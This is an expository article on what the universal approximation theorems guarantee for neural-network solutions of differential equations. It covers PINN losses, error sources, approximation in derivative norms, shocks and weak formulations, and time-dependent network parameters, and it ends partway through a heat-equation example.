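# Universal approximation theorems and neural solutions of differential equations: what is guaranteed and what is not

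## What do the theorems say, and how does a network stand in for a solution?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, made by adding and nesting copies of one simple nonlinear function. A universal approximation theorem is a proof that networks of a given kind, with no limit on their size, can approximate every function in some broad class as closely as desired. Mathematicians proved the best-known of these theorems between 1989 and 1993.

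People who solve differential equations with neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorems. A differential equation describes an unknown function, such as the temperature along a metal bar over time, through a relation among its rates of change, and solving the equation means finding the function. Engineers usually compute approximate values of the function on a grid. A newer approach represents the function with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters until it nearly satisfies the equation. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (De Ryck and Mishra, 2024), a long review, gives the rationale that networks are universal approximators, so one can search among them for the one that violates the equation least. This is reasonable motivation, but whether it is also a guarantee depends on the exact wording of the theorems, which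 people tend to quote loosely.

### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest useful network takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns

$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each term $\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$ is a neuron. It multiplies the inputs by the numbers in $w_j$, adds the products, shifts the sum by $b_j$ and applies the activation function $\sigma$, a fixed nonlinear function that is usually the same in every neuron. Common choices are the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, tanh, which is also S-shaped, the ReLU $\max(0,z)$, and sine. The numbers $a_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the network's weights, written together as $\theta$; the $b_j$ are also called biases or thresholds. The number of neurons $m$ is the width. A network with two inputs and a width of 100 has 400 weights.

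A deeper network feeds the outputs of one row of neurons into another row before the final sum. Each row is a hidden layer, and the number of hidden layers is the depth. (Some authors also count the final sum as a layer, so the same network can have depth one in one paper and two in another.) Once $\sigma$, width and depth are fixed, the formula describes a family of functions, one for each setting of $\theta$, and training is the search for a good setting.

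### The classical theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, let $\sigma$ be any continuous function that tends to 0 at $-\infty$ and to 1 at $+\infty$. He proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some sum $N$ of the form above satisfies $|N(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube.

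Mathematicians shorten this to "one-hidden-layer networks are dense in the continuous functions, in the uniform norm, on compact sets". A norm measures the size of a function, and so the distance between two functions. The uniform norm of $N-f$ is the largest gap between $N$ and $f$ anywhere in the region, so if it is small, $N$ is close to $f$ everywhere. Dense means that every continuous function has networks as close to it as we like, just as every real number has fractions as close to it as we like, even though most real numbers are not fractions. A compact set, for regions of ordinary space, is one that is bounded and includes its own edge. The restriction to compact sets is needed because a finite sum of logistic neurons levels off to a constant at each end of the line, so it cannot stay close to $\sin x$ on the whole line, though it can on any bounded interval fixed in advance.

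Funahashi, and Hornik with two colleagues, proved results closely related to Cybenko's in the same year, using quite different techniques (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*). Later papers soon weakened the condition on $\sigma$. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, needed only a continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation, and concluded that universality comes more from the architecture than from the particular $\sigma$. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that for locally bounded, piecewise continuous $\sigma$, one-hidden-layer networks are dense if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.

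The "only if" half is easy to see. If $\sigma(z)=z^2$, every neuron is a quadratic in $x$, and so is any sum of them, however many neurons the network has. The biases matter as well. Leshno and colleagues point out that neurons without biases, of the form $\sin(wx)$, are all odd functions, so no combination of them can approximate $\cos x$ on $[-1,1]$. Adding a bias fixes this, since $\sin(x+\pi/2)=\cos x$.

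### Why it holds in one dimension

A steep logistic neuron, $\sigma(\lambda(x-t))$ with $\lambda$ large, is almost 0 to the left of $t$ and almost 1 to the right. Subtracting a second one with its jump at $s>t$ leaves a bump that is close to 1 between $t$ and $s$ and close to 0 elsewhere. To approximate a curve $f$ on $[0,1]$, we can divide the interval into $m$ equal pieces and put a bump on each, with height equal to the value of $f$ at the piece's left end. The bumps add up to a staircase that follows the curve. Neighbouring bumps share an edge, so the two neurons at that edge merge into one, and one neuron per piece is enough.

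Mukherjee and Talukdar work out the error for exact steps. Suppose that $f$ never changes faster than at rate $C$. Within a piece of length $1/m$, the staircase is constant and $f$ differs from it by at most $C/m$, so $m=\lceil C/\varepsilon\rceil$ neurons reach the tolerance $\varepsilon$. For one full sine wave, $f(x)=\sin(2\pi x)$, the rate is $2\pi$, and an accuracy of 0.01 takes 629 neurons. The jumps of real sigmoids slope slightly, so the network takes values between two neighbouring steps near an edge, and each neuron is slightly off elsewhere. Both errors vanish as $\lambda$ grows, provided the first jump sits a little to the left of 0. The function $f$ does not need a maximum rate of change, because the interval is compact (closed and bounded), and for any continuous function on such an interval, some grid is so fine that the function barely changes within any piece.

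ReLU networks fit the same argument, because two ReLU neurons make one step: $\max(0,\lambda(x-t))-\max(0,\lambda(x-t)-1)$ climbs from 0 to 1 and stays there. Sine never settles down, so it needs another route. Leshno and colleagues take the difference of two nearly identical neurons,

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+b)-\sigma(wx+b)}{h},$$

which is itself a small network, and let $h$ shrink. The limit is $x\,\sigma'(wx+b)$. Doing this $k$ times and then setting $w=0$ leaves $x^k$ times the constant $\sigma^{(k)}(b)$, the $k$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at $b$. If $\sigma$ is smooth and not a polynomial, that constant is nonzero for some $b$. Networks therefore come arbitrarily close to every power of $x$, hence to every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem polynomials come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a closed interval.

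To approximate $x^5$ this way with $h=0.001$, the network needs output weights of around $10^{16}$ whose contributions cancel almost completely, so a computer that carries sixteen digits computes their sum inaccurately. Cybenko's theorem allows this because it does not limit how many neurons the network has or how large its weights are.

The bump construction does not carry over directly to several inputs, because a single neuron is constant along lines or planes, so the difference of two parallel neurons is a long ridge rather than a bump. Leshno and colleagues first approximate $f$ with a sum of functions that each depend on one linear combination $a\cdot x$ of the inputs, then treat each of those as a one-dimensional problem. A sum of ridges need not be a ridge. For example, $\sin x\cos t=\tfrac12\sin(x+t)+\tfrac12\sin(x-t)$.

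Cybenko argued by contradiction. If networks were not dense, there would be a nonzero distribution of positive and negative mass on the cube against which every neuron integrates to zero. By sharpening the neurons into step functions, he showed that every half-space would then have zero total mass, which forces the distribution to be zero. The proof is short and general, but it does not construct a network.

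### For each function and each tolerance, some network

The order of the quantifiers matters because the width $m$ and weights $\theta$ are chosen after the function $f$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and may depend on both. No single network approximates all functions. The theorems don't bound $m$ in advance, and their proofs don't describe how to find $\theta$.

The people who proved the theorems were clear about this. Cybenko wrote at the end of his paper that he had dealt only with existence, and he suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik warned that his result did not mean all activation functions would work equally well in practice, and Leshno and colleagues said on their first page that they would not address learning. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the same two gaps, how many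 neurons are needed and how to find the weights. For differential equations, *Global Convergence of DGM and PINN Algorithms for Solving Nonlinear PDEs* (Sirignano, Spiliopoulos and Cohen, 2026) separates the proof that a good network exists from the question of whether gradient descent, the standard training method, finds one.

The staircase construction uses the heights $f(t_j)$, so we can build it only if we already know $f$. When we solve a differential equation, $f$ is the unknown, so we need a way to judge a network without knowing $f$, which the equation itself provides.

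### The convection equation and its residual

The convection equation describes a profile that drifts along at constant speed without changing shape, like a patch of dye in a steady current:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0.$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the height of the profile at position $x$ and time $t$, and $\beta$ is its speed. The equation is the simplest of the conservation laws that De Ryck and Mishra use as test cases, with flux $\beta u$. It has infinitely many solutions on its own, because any profile moving at speed $\beta$ satisfies it. An initial condition sets the starting profile, here $u(x,0)=\sin x$. A boundary condition fixes what happens at the ends of the interval, here $0\le x\le 2\pi$. The condition used here is periodic, $u(0,t)=u(2\pi,t)$, so whatever leaves at one end comes back at the other. The solution is then $u(x,t)=\sin(x-\beta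 t)$. It satisfies the equation because its time derivative is $-\beta\cos(x-\beta t)$ and $\beta$ times its space derivative is $\beta\cos(x-\beta t)$, which sum to zero.

The residual of a candidate $v$ is the left-hand side of the equation evaluated at $v$, $\partial v/\partial t+\beta\,\partial v/\partial x$. It can be computed without knowing the true solution. For example, a wave that moves at the wrong speed $c$, $v=\sin(x-ct)$, has the residual $(\beta-c)\cos(x-ct)$. A zero residual is not enough to identify the solution, because $v=0$ has zero residual and satisfies the boundary condition but not the initial condition.

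One neuron with a sine activation solves this problem exactly, for any speed $\beta$ and any time interval. With inputs $x$ and $t$, input weights $1$ and $-\beta$, bias 0 and output weight 1, it computes $\sin(x-\beta t)$. A tanh network can only approximate this solution.

### Three ways to use the network

The most direct use is a space-time network $u_\theta(x,t)$, which takes position and time as inputs and has one fixed set of weights for the whole time interval from 0 to some final time $T$. People usually train it as a physics-informed neural network, or PINN. De Ryck and Mishra trace the idea to papers by Dissanayake and Phan-Thien and by Lagaris and colleagues in the 1990s, and the name and modern form to Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis in 2018 and 2019. Training lowers a loss, a single number that adds up every violation. For one space dimension with periodic ends, *Random Neural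 Network Expressivity for Non-Linear Partial Differential Equations* (2026) has a standard form of it, which for the convection equation becomes

$$J(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big|\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial x}\Big|^2(x_i,t_i)+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|u_\theta(\tilde x_i,0)-\sin\tilde x_i\big|^2+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|u_\theta(0,\tilde t_i)-u_\theta(2\pi,\tilde t_i)\big|^2.$$

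The first sum is the mean squared residual at $M$ chosen points $(x_i,t_i)$ in space and time, called collocation points. The other two measure the errors in the initial condition, at positions $\tilde x_i$, and in the boundary condition, at times $\tilde t_i$. Users often multiply these two by chosen weights. The derivatives come from automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the network and is exact up to rounding, so no grid is needed. An optimizer then adjusts $\theta$ in many thousands of small steps to reduce $J$.

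This can work very well. In *Binary Black Hole Puncture Initial Data with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Assumpção, Brevis and colleagues (2026) computed starting data for simulations of two black holes. Their network had four hidden layers of 40 tanh neurons, with about 5,000 weights, and its solution in three dimensions agreed with a conventional solver's to about one part in 100,000. However, their equation does not involve time.

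A time-stepped network takes only the position as input, and its weights change with time, so the approximation at time $t$ is $u_{\theta(t)}(x)$. The method fits the network to the initial profile once, then changes the weights so that the function they represent obeys the equation. In the convection example, the network starts as $\sin(x+b)$ with $b=0$. When $b$ changes, the function changes at the rate $\cos(x+b)\,db/dt$, while the equation requires $-\beta\cos(x+b)$. So $db/dt=-\beta$, and the bias decreases at a constant rate while the other parameters stay fixed. In general, no change in the weights matches the required rate exactly, so at each instant the method picks the change with the smallest residual.

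A one-step network takes the whole state at one time as input, for instance the values of $u$ at $n$ grid points, and outputs the state a fixed step $\Delta t$ later. Feeding the output back in gives the state at $2\Delta t$, $3\Delta t$, and so on. For the convection equation, the exact map shifts the profile by $\beta\Delta t$. If that shift is a whole number of grid spacings, the network only has to move each value to another grid point. The training data are usually pairs of states from a conventional solver. De Ryck and Mishra discuss the map from an initial condition to the state at a later time as an instance of operator learning, where the target is a rule that acts on functions. A one-step network needs extra training data, but it can be used for many initial profiles, whereas an ordinary PINN is trained for only one.

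The classical theorem applies to all of these networks, but on different compact sets. For the space-time network, the set is the rectangle of positions and times up to $T$, so $T$ has to be chosen beforehand. For the time-stepped network, it is the interval of positions. The theorem guarantees that a good network exists at each instant, but not that the weights at neighbouring instants are close. For the one-step network, it is a bounded collection of states in a space with one dimension per grid point, and the theorem covers a single application of the map, not repeated applications.

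### Where the error comes from

Suppose that a PINN has finished training and its answer is off by some amount. Assumpção and colleagues split the blame with two intermediate networks of the same architecture. Call $u_{\text{train}}$ the network that training delivers, $u_{\text{points}}$ the one with the lowest possible loss at the chosen collocation points, and $u_{\text{all}}$ the one with the lowest possible loss when integrals over the whole domain replace the sums. Going from $u_{\text{train}}$ to the true solution $u$ by way of the other two cannot be shorter than going directly, so

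$$\|u_{\text{train}}-u\|\le\underbrace{\|u_{\text{train}}-u_{\text{points}}\|}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{\|u_{\text{points}}-u_{\text{all}}\|}_{\text{quadrature}}+\underbrace{\|u_{\text{all}}-u\|}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Optimization error comes from training that stops short of the best attainable weights. Quadrature error comes from checking the equation at only finitely many points. Assumpção and colleagues call it generalization error, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) calls it estimation or quadrature error. Approximation error arises because a network of the chosen size and kind may be unable to match $u$, even with the best weights.

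The classical theorem concerns only the approximation error, and it does not fully control it. It shows that *some* sufficiently large network is close to $u$, while $u_{\text{all}}$ is the network that violates the equation least. Linking the two requires control of derivatives as well as values. A best network may not exist, because the weights can grow without bound as the candidates improve, as they did in the approximation of $x^5$. Assumpção and colleagues assume for simplicity that the minimizers exist. De Ryck and Mishra split the loss instead of the distance, so they need a separate inequality, a stability estimate for the equation, to show that a small loss implies a small error.

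The convection equation shows how separate these errors are. Suppose that all the collocation and initial points sit at multiples of $2\pi/n$ in $x$, for some whole number $n$, and consider

$$v(x,t)=\sin(x-\beta t)+A\,(1-\cos nx).$$

The extra term and its slope both vanish at each of those positions, so the loss is exactly zero. Halfway between them, $v$ is wrong by $2A$, and $A$ can be arbitrarily large. Three sine neurons represent $v$ exactly, so the error comes entirely from the quadrature. Choosing the points at random avoids this particular problem.

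A single sine neuron cannot represent the extra term, and its approximation error is zero because it equals the solution when the input weights are $1$ and $-\beta$, the bias is 0, and the output weight is 1. Training from a random start can still fail to find these values, and then the whole error is optimization error.

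## If a network is close to the solution, does it nearly satisfy the equation?

A network close to the solution does not necessarily come close to satisfying the equation. The residual contains derivatives, and the classical universal approximation theorem guarantees closeness only in values. Two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes.

The heat equation shows how far apart the two can drift. It describes the temperature $u(x,t)$ along a thin bar,

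$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

in units that make the material's constant equal to 1. With the starting profile $\sin x$ and periodic ends at $0$ and $2\pi$, the solution is $e^{-t}\sin x$: the profile keeps its shape and fades. Now add a small, fast wiggle to it,

$$v(x,t)=e^{-t}\sin x+\delta\sin(kx),\qquad \delta=0.001,\quad k=1000.$$

The value error is never more than 0.001. But differentiating $\sin(kx)$ twice multiplies it by $-k^2$, so the residual is

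$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t}-\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}=\delta k^2\sin(kx)=1000\,\sin(1000x).$$

The residual of $v$ has a mean square of 500,000. The constant function 0 is useless as an answer, but it has zero residual and a mean squared error of 0.5 in the initial condition. A PINN loss with equal weights is therefore about a million times larger for $v$ than for the constant. Adding the wiggle to a network takes only one extra sine neuron. For the convection equation, which has only first derivatives, the same wiggle produces a residual of amplitude $\beta\delta k=\beta$.

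The staircase used to prove the classical theorem in one dimension has the same defect. It is almost flat between jumps, so its slope is near 0 even where the slope of $\sin(2\pi x)$ is $2\pi$. Using more and narrower steps brings the values closer, but the slope between jumps stays near 0. De Ryck and Mishra conclude that, for PINNs, a guarantee about the largest difference in value does not show that any network has a small residual.

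### Theorems that include the derivatives

The remedy is a stricter norm, $\|f\|_{C^K}$, defined as the largest absolute value that $f$ or any of its partial derivatives up to order $K$ takes in the region. The wiggle above has size 0.001 in the $C^0$ (uniform) norm but 1000 in the $C^2$ norm.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1990 that networks with one hidden layer are dense in this norm too. Their condition on the activation, as Hornik restates it, is that for some $\ell\ge K$ it has $\ell$ continuous derivatives and the absolute value of the $\ell$-th has a finite, nonzero integral over the whole line. Tanh meets this condition, but sine does not, because $|\cos z|$ has an infinite integral. A year later, Hornik removed the integral condition and showed that any bounded, nonconstant activation with $K$ continuous derivatives works, including sine. Differential equations were not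 the main motive for this work; *Neural network representation and learning of mappings and their derivatives*, by White, Hornik and colleagues, mentions robotics, chaotic dynamics, control and sensitivity analysis.

In one dimension the argument is short. Suppose $u$ has two continuous derivatives on $[0,1]$. Weierstrass's theorem gives a polynomial within $\varepsilon$ of $u''$. Integrating it twice, starting from the true values $u'(0)$ and $u(0)$, gives a polynomial $P$ whose slope is within $\varepsilon$ of $u'$ and whose value is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $u$. Networks can approximate $P$ and its derivatives by the same trick of subtracting nearly identical neurons, because for a smooth activation the derivatives of the difference converge along with its values. In the simplest case, a single neuron $\tanh(hx)/h$ approximates $x$. With $h=0.01$, on $[0,1]$ the value is off by at most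 about 0.00003, the slope by 0.0001 and the second derivative by 0.0002.

This argument does not show how fast the error falls. De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021), in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks*, supplied rates. If $f$ has $s$ bounded derivatives on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, then for every sufficiently large whole number $N$ there is a tanh network $f_N$ with two hidden layers such that

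$$\|f-f_N\|_{C^k}\le C\,\frac{(\ln cN)^k}{N^{\,s-k}}\qquad\text{for } k=0,1,\dots,s-1.$$

The first layer's width grows like $N$ and the second's like $N^d$. The constants $C$ and $c$ depend on $f$, $d$, $s$ and $k$ but not on $N$, and the paper gives explicit formulas for them. Each derivative multiplies the error bound by $N$ and a logarithmic factor. With inputs $x$ and $t$ and a solution that has four bounded derivatives, doubling $N$ divides the error bound by about 16 for the solution's values but only by about 4 for its second derivatives.

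The proof improves on the staircase by dividing the cube into $N^d$ small cubes, replacing $f$ on each by a polynomial of degree $s-1$, and gluing the pieces together with bumps that add up to almost 1. The bumps are steep, with slopes of order $N\ln N$. When we differentiate the glued function, those slopes multiply the local errors, which are of order $N^{-s}$, and the product is of order $N^{-(s-1)}\ln N$. For a staircase the pieces are constants and $s=1$, so the product is $\ln N$, which does not shrink as $N$ grows. The theorem stops at $k=s-1$ for the same reason. The second hidden layer multiplies the polynomials by the bumps.

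*Direct and Indirect Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dirichlet Boundary Control* (2026), which studies how to control heat-type equations through their boundary values, takes its approximation rate from this result.

*On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) extends the density statement, but not the rates, from the unit cube to any bounded Lipschitz domain. The boundary of such a domain looks locally like the graph of a function of bounded steepness, so it can have corners but not cusps. Proposition 2.3 fixes any number of hidden layers from two upwards and lets the width grow. Tanh networks are then dense, in the $C^K$ norm for every $K$, among the smooth functions on the domain whose derivatives are all bounded up to the boundary.

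### From close derivatives to a small residual

Let $u$ solve the heat equation exactly and let $v$ be a network. Since $u$ has zero residual, we can subtract it for free:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t}-\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}=\frac{\partial (v-u)}{\partial t}-\frac{\partial^2 (v-u)}{\partial x^2}.$$

If $\|v-u\|_{C^2}\le\eta$, each term on the right is at most $\eta$, so the residual is at most $2\eta$ everywhere. The density theorem lets us choose $\eta$ as small as we like.

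For the convection equation the same step needs only first derivatives, and $\|v-u\|_{C^1}\le\eta$ gives a residual of at most $(1+|\beta|)\eta$. The initial condition is off by at most $\eta$ and the two ends differ by at most $2\eta$, so the whole PINN loss satisfies

$$J\le\big((1+|\beta|)^2+5\big)\,\eta^2,$$

whichever collocation points we use. So whenever the solution is smooth enough, networks with arbitrarily small loss exist. At a speed of $\beta=30$, though, the derivatives have to match about 15 times more closely than at $\beta=1$ for the same bound on the residual. (Whether a small loss in turn implies a small error is a separate question, taken up later.)

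Nonlinear equations need one more line. Burgers' equation, $\partial u/\partial t+u\,\partial u/\partial x=0$, is the convection equation with the speed replaced by the height of the wave. Subtracting the exact solution leaves

$$\frac{\partial (v-u)}{\partial t}+v\,\frac{\partial (v-u)}{\partial x}+(v-u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}.$$

If $|u|\le M$ and $|\partial u/\partial x|\le G$, this is at most $\eta\,(1+M+\eta+G)$. The bound now depends on how steep the solution itself is.

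The number of derivatives required can be large. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in a periodic box, De Ryck and Mishra prove that the residual of a suitable tanh network falls like $N^{-1}$, up to logarithms, in the least demanding case of their theorem. In two dimensions, this case requires a starting velocity with more than seven derivatives, and the result holds only over some time interval $[0, T]$ on which a smooth solution exists.

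There is also a way to get by with closeness in value, if we know something about the network's higher derivatives. Let $f=v-u$ on a periodic interval, with $|f|\le\delta$ and fourth derivative at most $B$. The quotient $(f(x+h)-2f(x)+f(x-h))/h^2$ is at most $4\delta/h^2$ and differs from $f''(x)$ by at most $Bh^2/12$. Choosing the best $h$ gives

$$|f''|\le 2\sqrt{\delta B/3}.$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and $B=1$, the second derivative is off by at most 0.04. For the wiggle, $B=\delta k^4=10^9$ and the bound is 1155, close to the true error of 1000. De Ryck and Mishra prove a general version for derivatives of any order. They warn that its assumption can fail, because the networks' higher derivatives may grow with network size.

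### Where the conditions bite

The activation function must have derivatives up to the order of the equation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are 0 everywhere except at the kinks, where they do not exist. A ReLU network that closely follows $\sin x$ and ignores $t$ therefore has zero residual in the heat equation away from the kinks. It also closely fits the initial condition, but its temperature stays constant in time, while the true solution decays. Doumèche and colleagues prefer tanh to ReLU for this reason. A later section covers how ReLU networks perform in practice.

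The region must be bounded, as in the classical theorem, and its shape matters too. Hornik gives the example of the interval from $-1$ to $1$ with the point 0 removed, and the function that is 0 on the left part and 1 on the right. Every derivative of this function exists and equals 0 throughout the region, but no network comes closer to it than $\tfrac12$.

The reason applies to every jump. Suppose $f$ tends to $a$ as $x$ approaches $x_0$ from the left and to $b$ from the right, and suppose a continuous function $g$ satisfies $|g-f|\le e$ at all points near $x_0$. Approaching from the left gives $|g(x_0)-a|\le e$, because $g$ is continuous. Approaching from the right gives $|g(x_0)-b|\le e$. Therefore

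$$|b-a|\le|b-g(x_0)|+|g(x_0)-a|\le 2e,$$

and $e$ is at least half the jump. Networks with tanh, sine or ReLU neurons are continuous, whatever their size. De Ryck and Mishra remark in passing that the universal approximation theorems cover any measurable function in the largest-difference norm, which this argument rules out.

Networks can still approximate a discontinuous function on average. The single neuron $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(\lambda x)$ is wrong by $\tfrac12$ next to the jump, but the area between it and the step is $\ln 2/\lambda$, which is 0.007 for $\lambda=100$ and vanishes as $\lambda$ grows. Hornik proved that networks with any bounded, nonconstant activation come arbitrarily close, in the average norm, to every function with a finite average. They also come uniformly close to any measurable function outside a set of arbitrarily small total size.

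### A shock in Burgers' equation

A solution can develop a jump even when its initial data are smooth. This happens when Burgers' equation starts from $\sin x$ on a periodic interval. Each point of the profile moves at a speed equal to its own height, so the crest moves forward, the trough moves backward, and the profile between them steepens. At $x=\pi$ the slope at time $t$ is $-1/(1-t)$, which is $-10$ at $t=0.9$ and $-100$ at $t=0.99$. At $t=1$ the slope becomes infinite, and so does the constant $G$ in the residual bound. Up to any final time before 1, the solution is smooth and the theorems apply. After $t=1$ the solution has a shock, a jump that stays at $x=\pi$.

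At $t=\pi/2$ the solution jumps from $1$ to $-1$. A continuous function must have an error of at least half the jump somewhere near it, so no continuous network, of any size, has a largest error below 1. The constant function 0 already has a largest error of 1.

Some networks are close to a shock in the average norm but have very large residuals. The simplest shock stands still, with $u=1$ to the left of 0 and $u=-1$ to the right. The neuron $v=-\tanh(\lambda x)$ approximates it, and the area between the two is $2\ln2/\lambda$. The residual is $v\,\partial v/\partial x$, and the integral of its square is $4\lambda/15$. Going from $\lambda=100$ to $\lambda=1000$ reduces the area from 0.014 to 0.0014 but raises the integral from 27 to 267. Any steady profile has this problem, because $v^2/2$ drops by $\tfrac12$ as $v$ falls from 1 to 0. If the fall takes a distance $w$, the residual averages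 $1/(2w)$ in size. De Ryck, Mishra and Molinaro (2022), in *wPINNs*, conclude that minimizing the pointwise residual is futile for such solutions.

### Asking for fewer derivatives

Their way out is to change what it means to satisfy the equation. Multiply Burgers' equation by a smooth test function $\varphi(x,t)$ that vanishes at the edges of the region and at the initial and final times, integrate over space and time, and integrate by parts. The derivatives move from $u$ to $\varphi$:

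$$\iint\Big(u\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial t}+\frac{u^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x}\Big)dx\,dt=0.$$

A function that satisfies this for every test function is a weak solution, and it need not have any derivatives. If $u$ is a weak solution and both $|u|$ and $|v|$ are at most $M$, the left side evaluated at $v$ is at most

$$\Big(\max\Big|\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial t}\Big|+M\max\Big|\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x}\Big|\Big)\iint|v-u|\,dx\,dt.$$

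Closeness on average is enough to make the weak residual small. For $v=-\tanh(\lambda x)$, the weak residual is at most $\max|\partial\varphi/\partial x|/\lambda$ per unit of time, so it shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and the approximation improves.

Weak solutions may not be unique. If $u$ starts at $-1$ on the left and $1$ on the right, the jump can stay in place or open into a ramp of height $x/t$, and both satisfy the weak equation. An extra inequality, the entropy condition, selects the physical solution, which here is the ramp. De Ryck and colleagues build their residual from that inequality and prove the same kind of bound for it as the one above. They also show that a tanh network with two hidden layers and on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ neurons can come within $\varepsilon$ of such a solution in the average norm.

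The factor in front can be large, because a steep test function magnifies a small average error. With the exponents in De Ryck and Mishra's review, the error analysis must allow test functions with slopes up to order $\varepsilon^{-9}$, so guaranteeing a residual of $\varepsilon$ requires an average error of order $\varepsilon^{10}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is one part in ten billion, ignoring constants. The proof requires this accuracy, but practical methods use much less steep test functions. De Ryck and colleagues train a second network to find the test function with the largest residual, while *Efficient Weak-Entropy PINN for Solving Hyperbolic Conservation Laws* (2026) fixes a set of test functions beforehand and minimizes all the residuals together, which makes training more stable.

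Smooth problems benefit as well. In the fully weak form of the heat equation, the wiggle with the residual of 1000 contributes at most 0.001 times the integral of $|\partial\varphi/\partial t+\partial^2\varphi/\partial x^2|$. Some equations also allow a halfway version. The steady temperature with a heat source $f$ and both ends held at 0 satisfies $-u''=f$, and it is also the function that minimizes the energy

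$$E(w)=\int\Big(\tfrac12\,(w')^2-f\,w\Big)dx$$

among functions that vanish at the ends. The Deep Ritz method trains a network to lower this energy, which contains only first derivatives. For such functions $E(w)-E(u)=\tfrac12\int(w'-u')^2dx$, so the network has to match the slope of the solution on average and its second derivative not at all. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, accordingly measure the method's error in values and first derivatives only. With $f=\sin x$ on $[0,2\pi]$ the solution is $\sin x$, and adding the wiggle raises the energy from $-\pi/2$ to 0. That is exactly the energy of the constant function 0, so even this gentler measure gives the wiggly function no credit for being within 0.001 of the truth.

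## Can a network represent the solution at every time?

This question covers three different claims. The space-time claim is that one network $u_\theta(x,t)$ with fixed weights stays close to the solution at every position and every time from 0 to $T$. The snapshot claim is that one fixed architecture, taking only $x$ as input, can approximate the solution at each time with weights chosen for that time. The path claim adds that those weights can vary smoothly with time. A time-stepped network needs the path claim because the method computes how fast each weight should change.

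The previous two sections established that a network can approximate the solution over space and time, with time as one more input. If the solution is smooth, the network can also approximate its derivatives.

The snapshot claim needs a bound on the width that holds at every time, which the classical theorem does not give when applied at each time separately. We can get one by using finitely many networks, because the profiles $\sin(x-\beta t)$ at two times differ by at most $\beta$ times the time between them. For a tolerance of 0.1, we cut $[0,T]$ into pieces of length $0.1/\beta$, fit one network to the middle profile of each piece with an error of at most 0.05, and use that network for the whole piece. With $\beta=30$ and $T=1$, this takes 300 networks. We then give them all the width of the widest one by adding neurons with output weight 0 to the others.

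The slideshow is within 0.1 of the solution at every time, but its weights jump 299 times. Between jumps the weights are constant, so the time derivative is 0 and the residual is $\beta$ times the slope. This residual reaches about 30, so the slideshow satisfies the snapshot claim but does not approximately satisfy the equation.

### Slicing a space-time network

A space-time network gives a smooth path of parameters. At a fixed time $t$, its neuron $c\,\sigma(wx+at+b)$ is an ordinary neuron in $x$ with bias $at+b$. As $t$ increases, the bias changes at the constant rate $a$, while $c$ and $w$ stay fixed. Treating every neuron this way turns the space-time network into a time-stepped one. At a width of 100, the network at each time has 300 parameters instead of 400, and only the 100 biases change.

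Gaby and Ye (2024), in *Approximation of Solution Operators for High-dimensional PDEs*, prove that a feed-forward network of any depth with inputs $x$ and $t$ can be written as a network that takes only $x$ and whose first-layer biases change with time. The first hidden layer of the space-time network computes $\sigma(W_0x+w_0t+b_0)$, where $W_0$ is a matrix and $w_0$ and $b_0$ are vectors with one entry per neuron. Each later layer takes only the previous layer's outputs, so time enters only in the first. Setting the first-layer biases to $w_0t+b_0$ and keeping all other weights constant therefore reproduces the space-time network exactly for all $x$ and $t$. They add that the idea carries over to other architectures, because any neuron with time among its inputs can absorb it into its bias. For example, if time enters as $\sin t$, the bias is $a\sin t+b$, which is still smooth.

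Together, the slices are the same function of $x$ and $t$ as the original network, so they have the same error at every time and the same derivatives and residual. The space-time claim therefore implies both the snapshot claim and the path claim. For the convection equation, the slice of the exact solution at time $t$ is a single sine neuron with bias $-\beta t$.

Slicing a space-time network with one hidden layer at each time gives a network in $x$ whose biases change with time but whose output weights do not. Letting the output weights change too can save neurons. For example, the heat equation's solution $e^{-t}\sin x$ is a single sine neuron whose output weight decays. No space-time sine network with one hidden layer equals this solution, whatever its width, because at a fixed $x$ the network is a finite sum of constants and sine waves in $t$, and such a sum cannot decay to 0 unless it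 is always 0.

### The best network can jump

Slicing may use more neurons than necessary. An alternative is to fix a small architecture and take the best network at each time, but that network may change discontinuously even when the solution changes continuously.

Suppose the heat equation starts from $\sin x+2\sin 2x$. Each wave decays at its own rate, and the solution is

$$u(x,t)=e^{-t}\sin x+2e^{-4t}\sin 2x.$$

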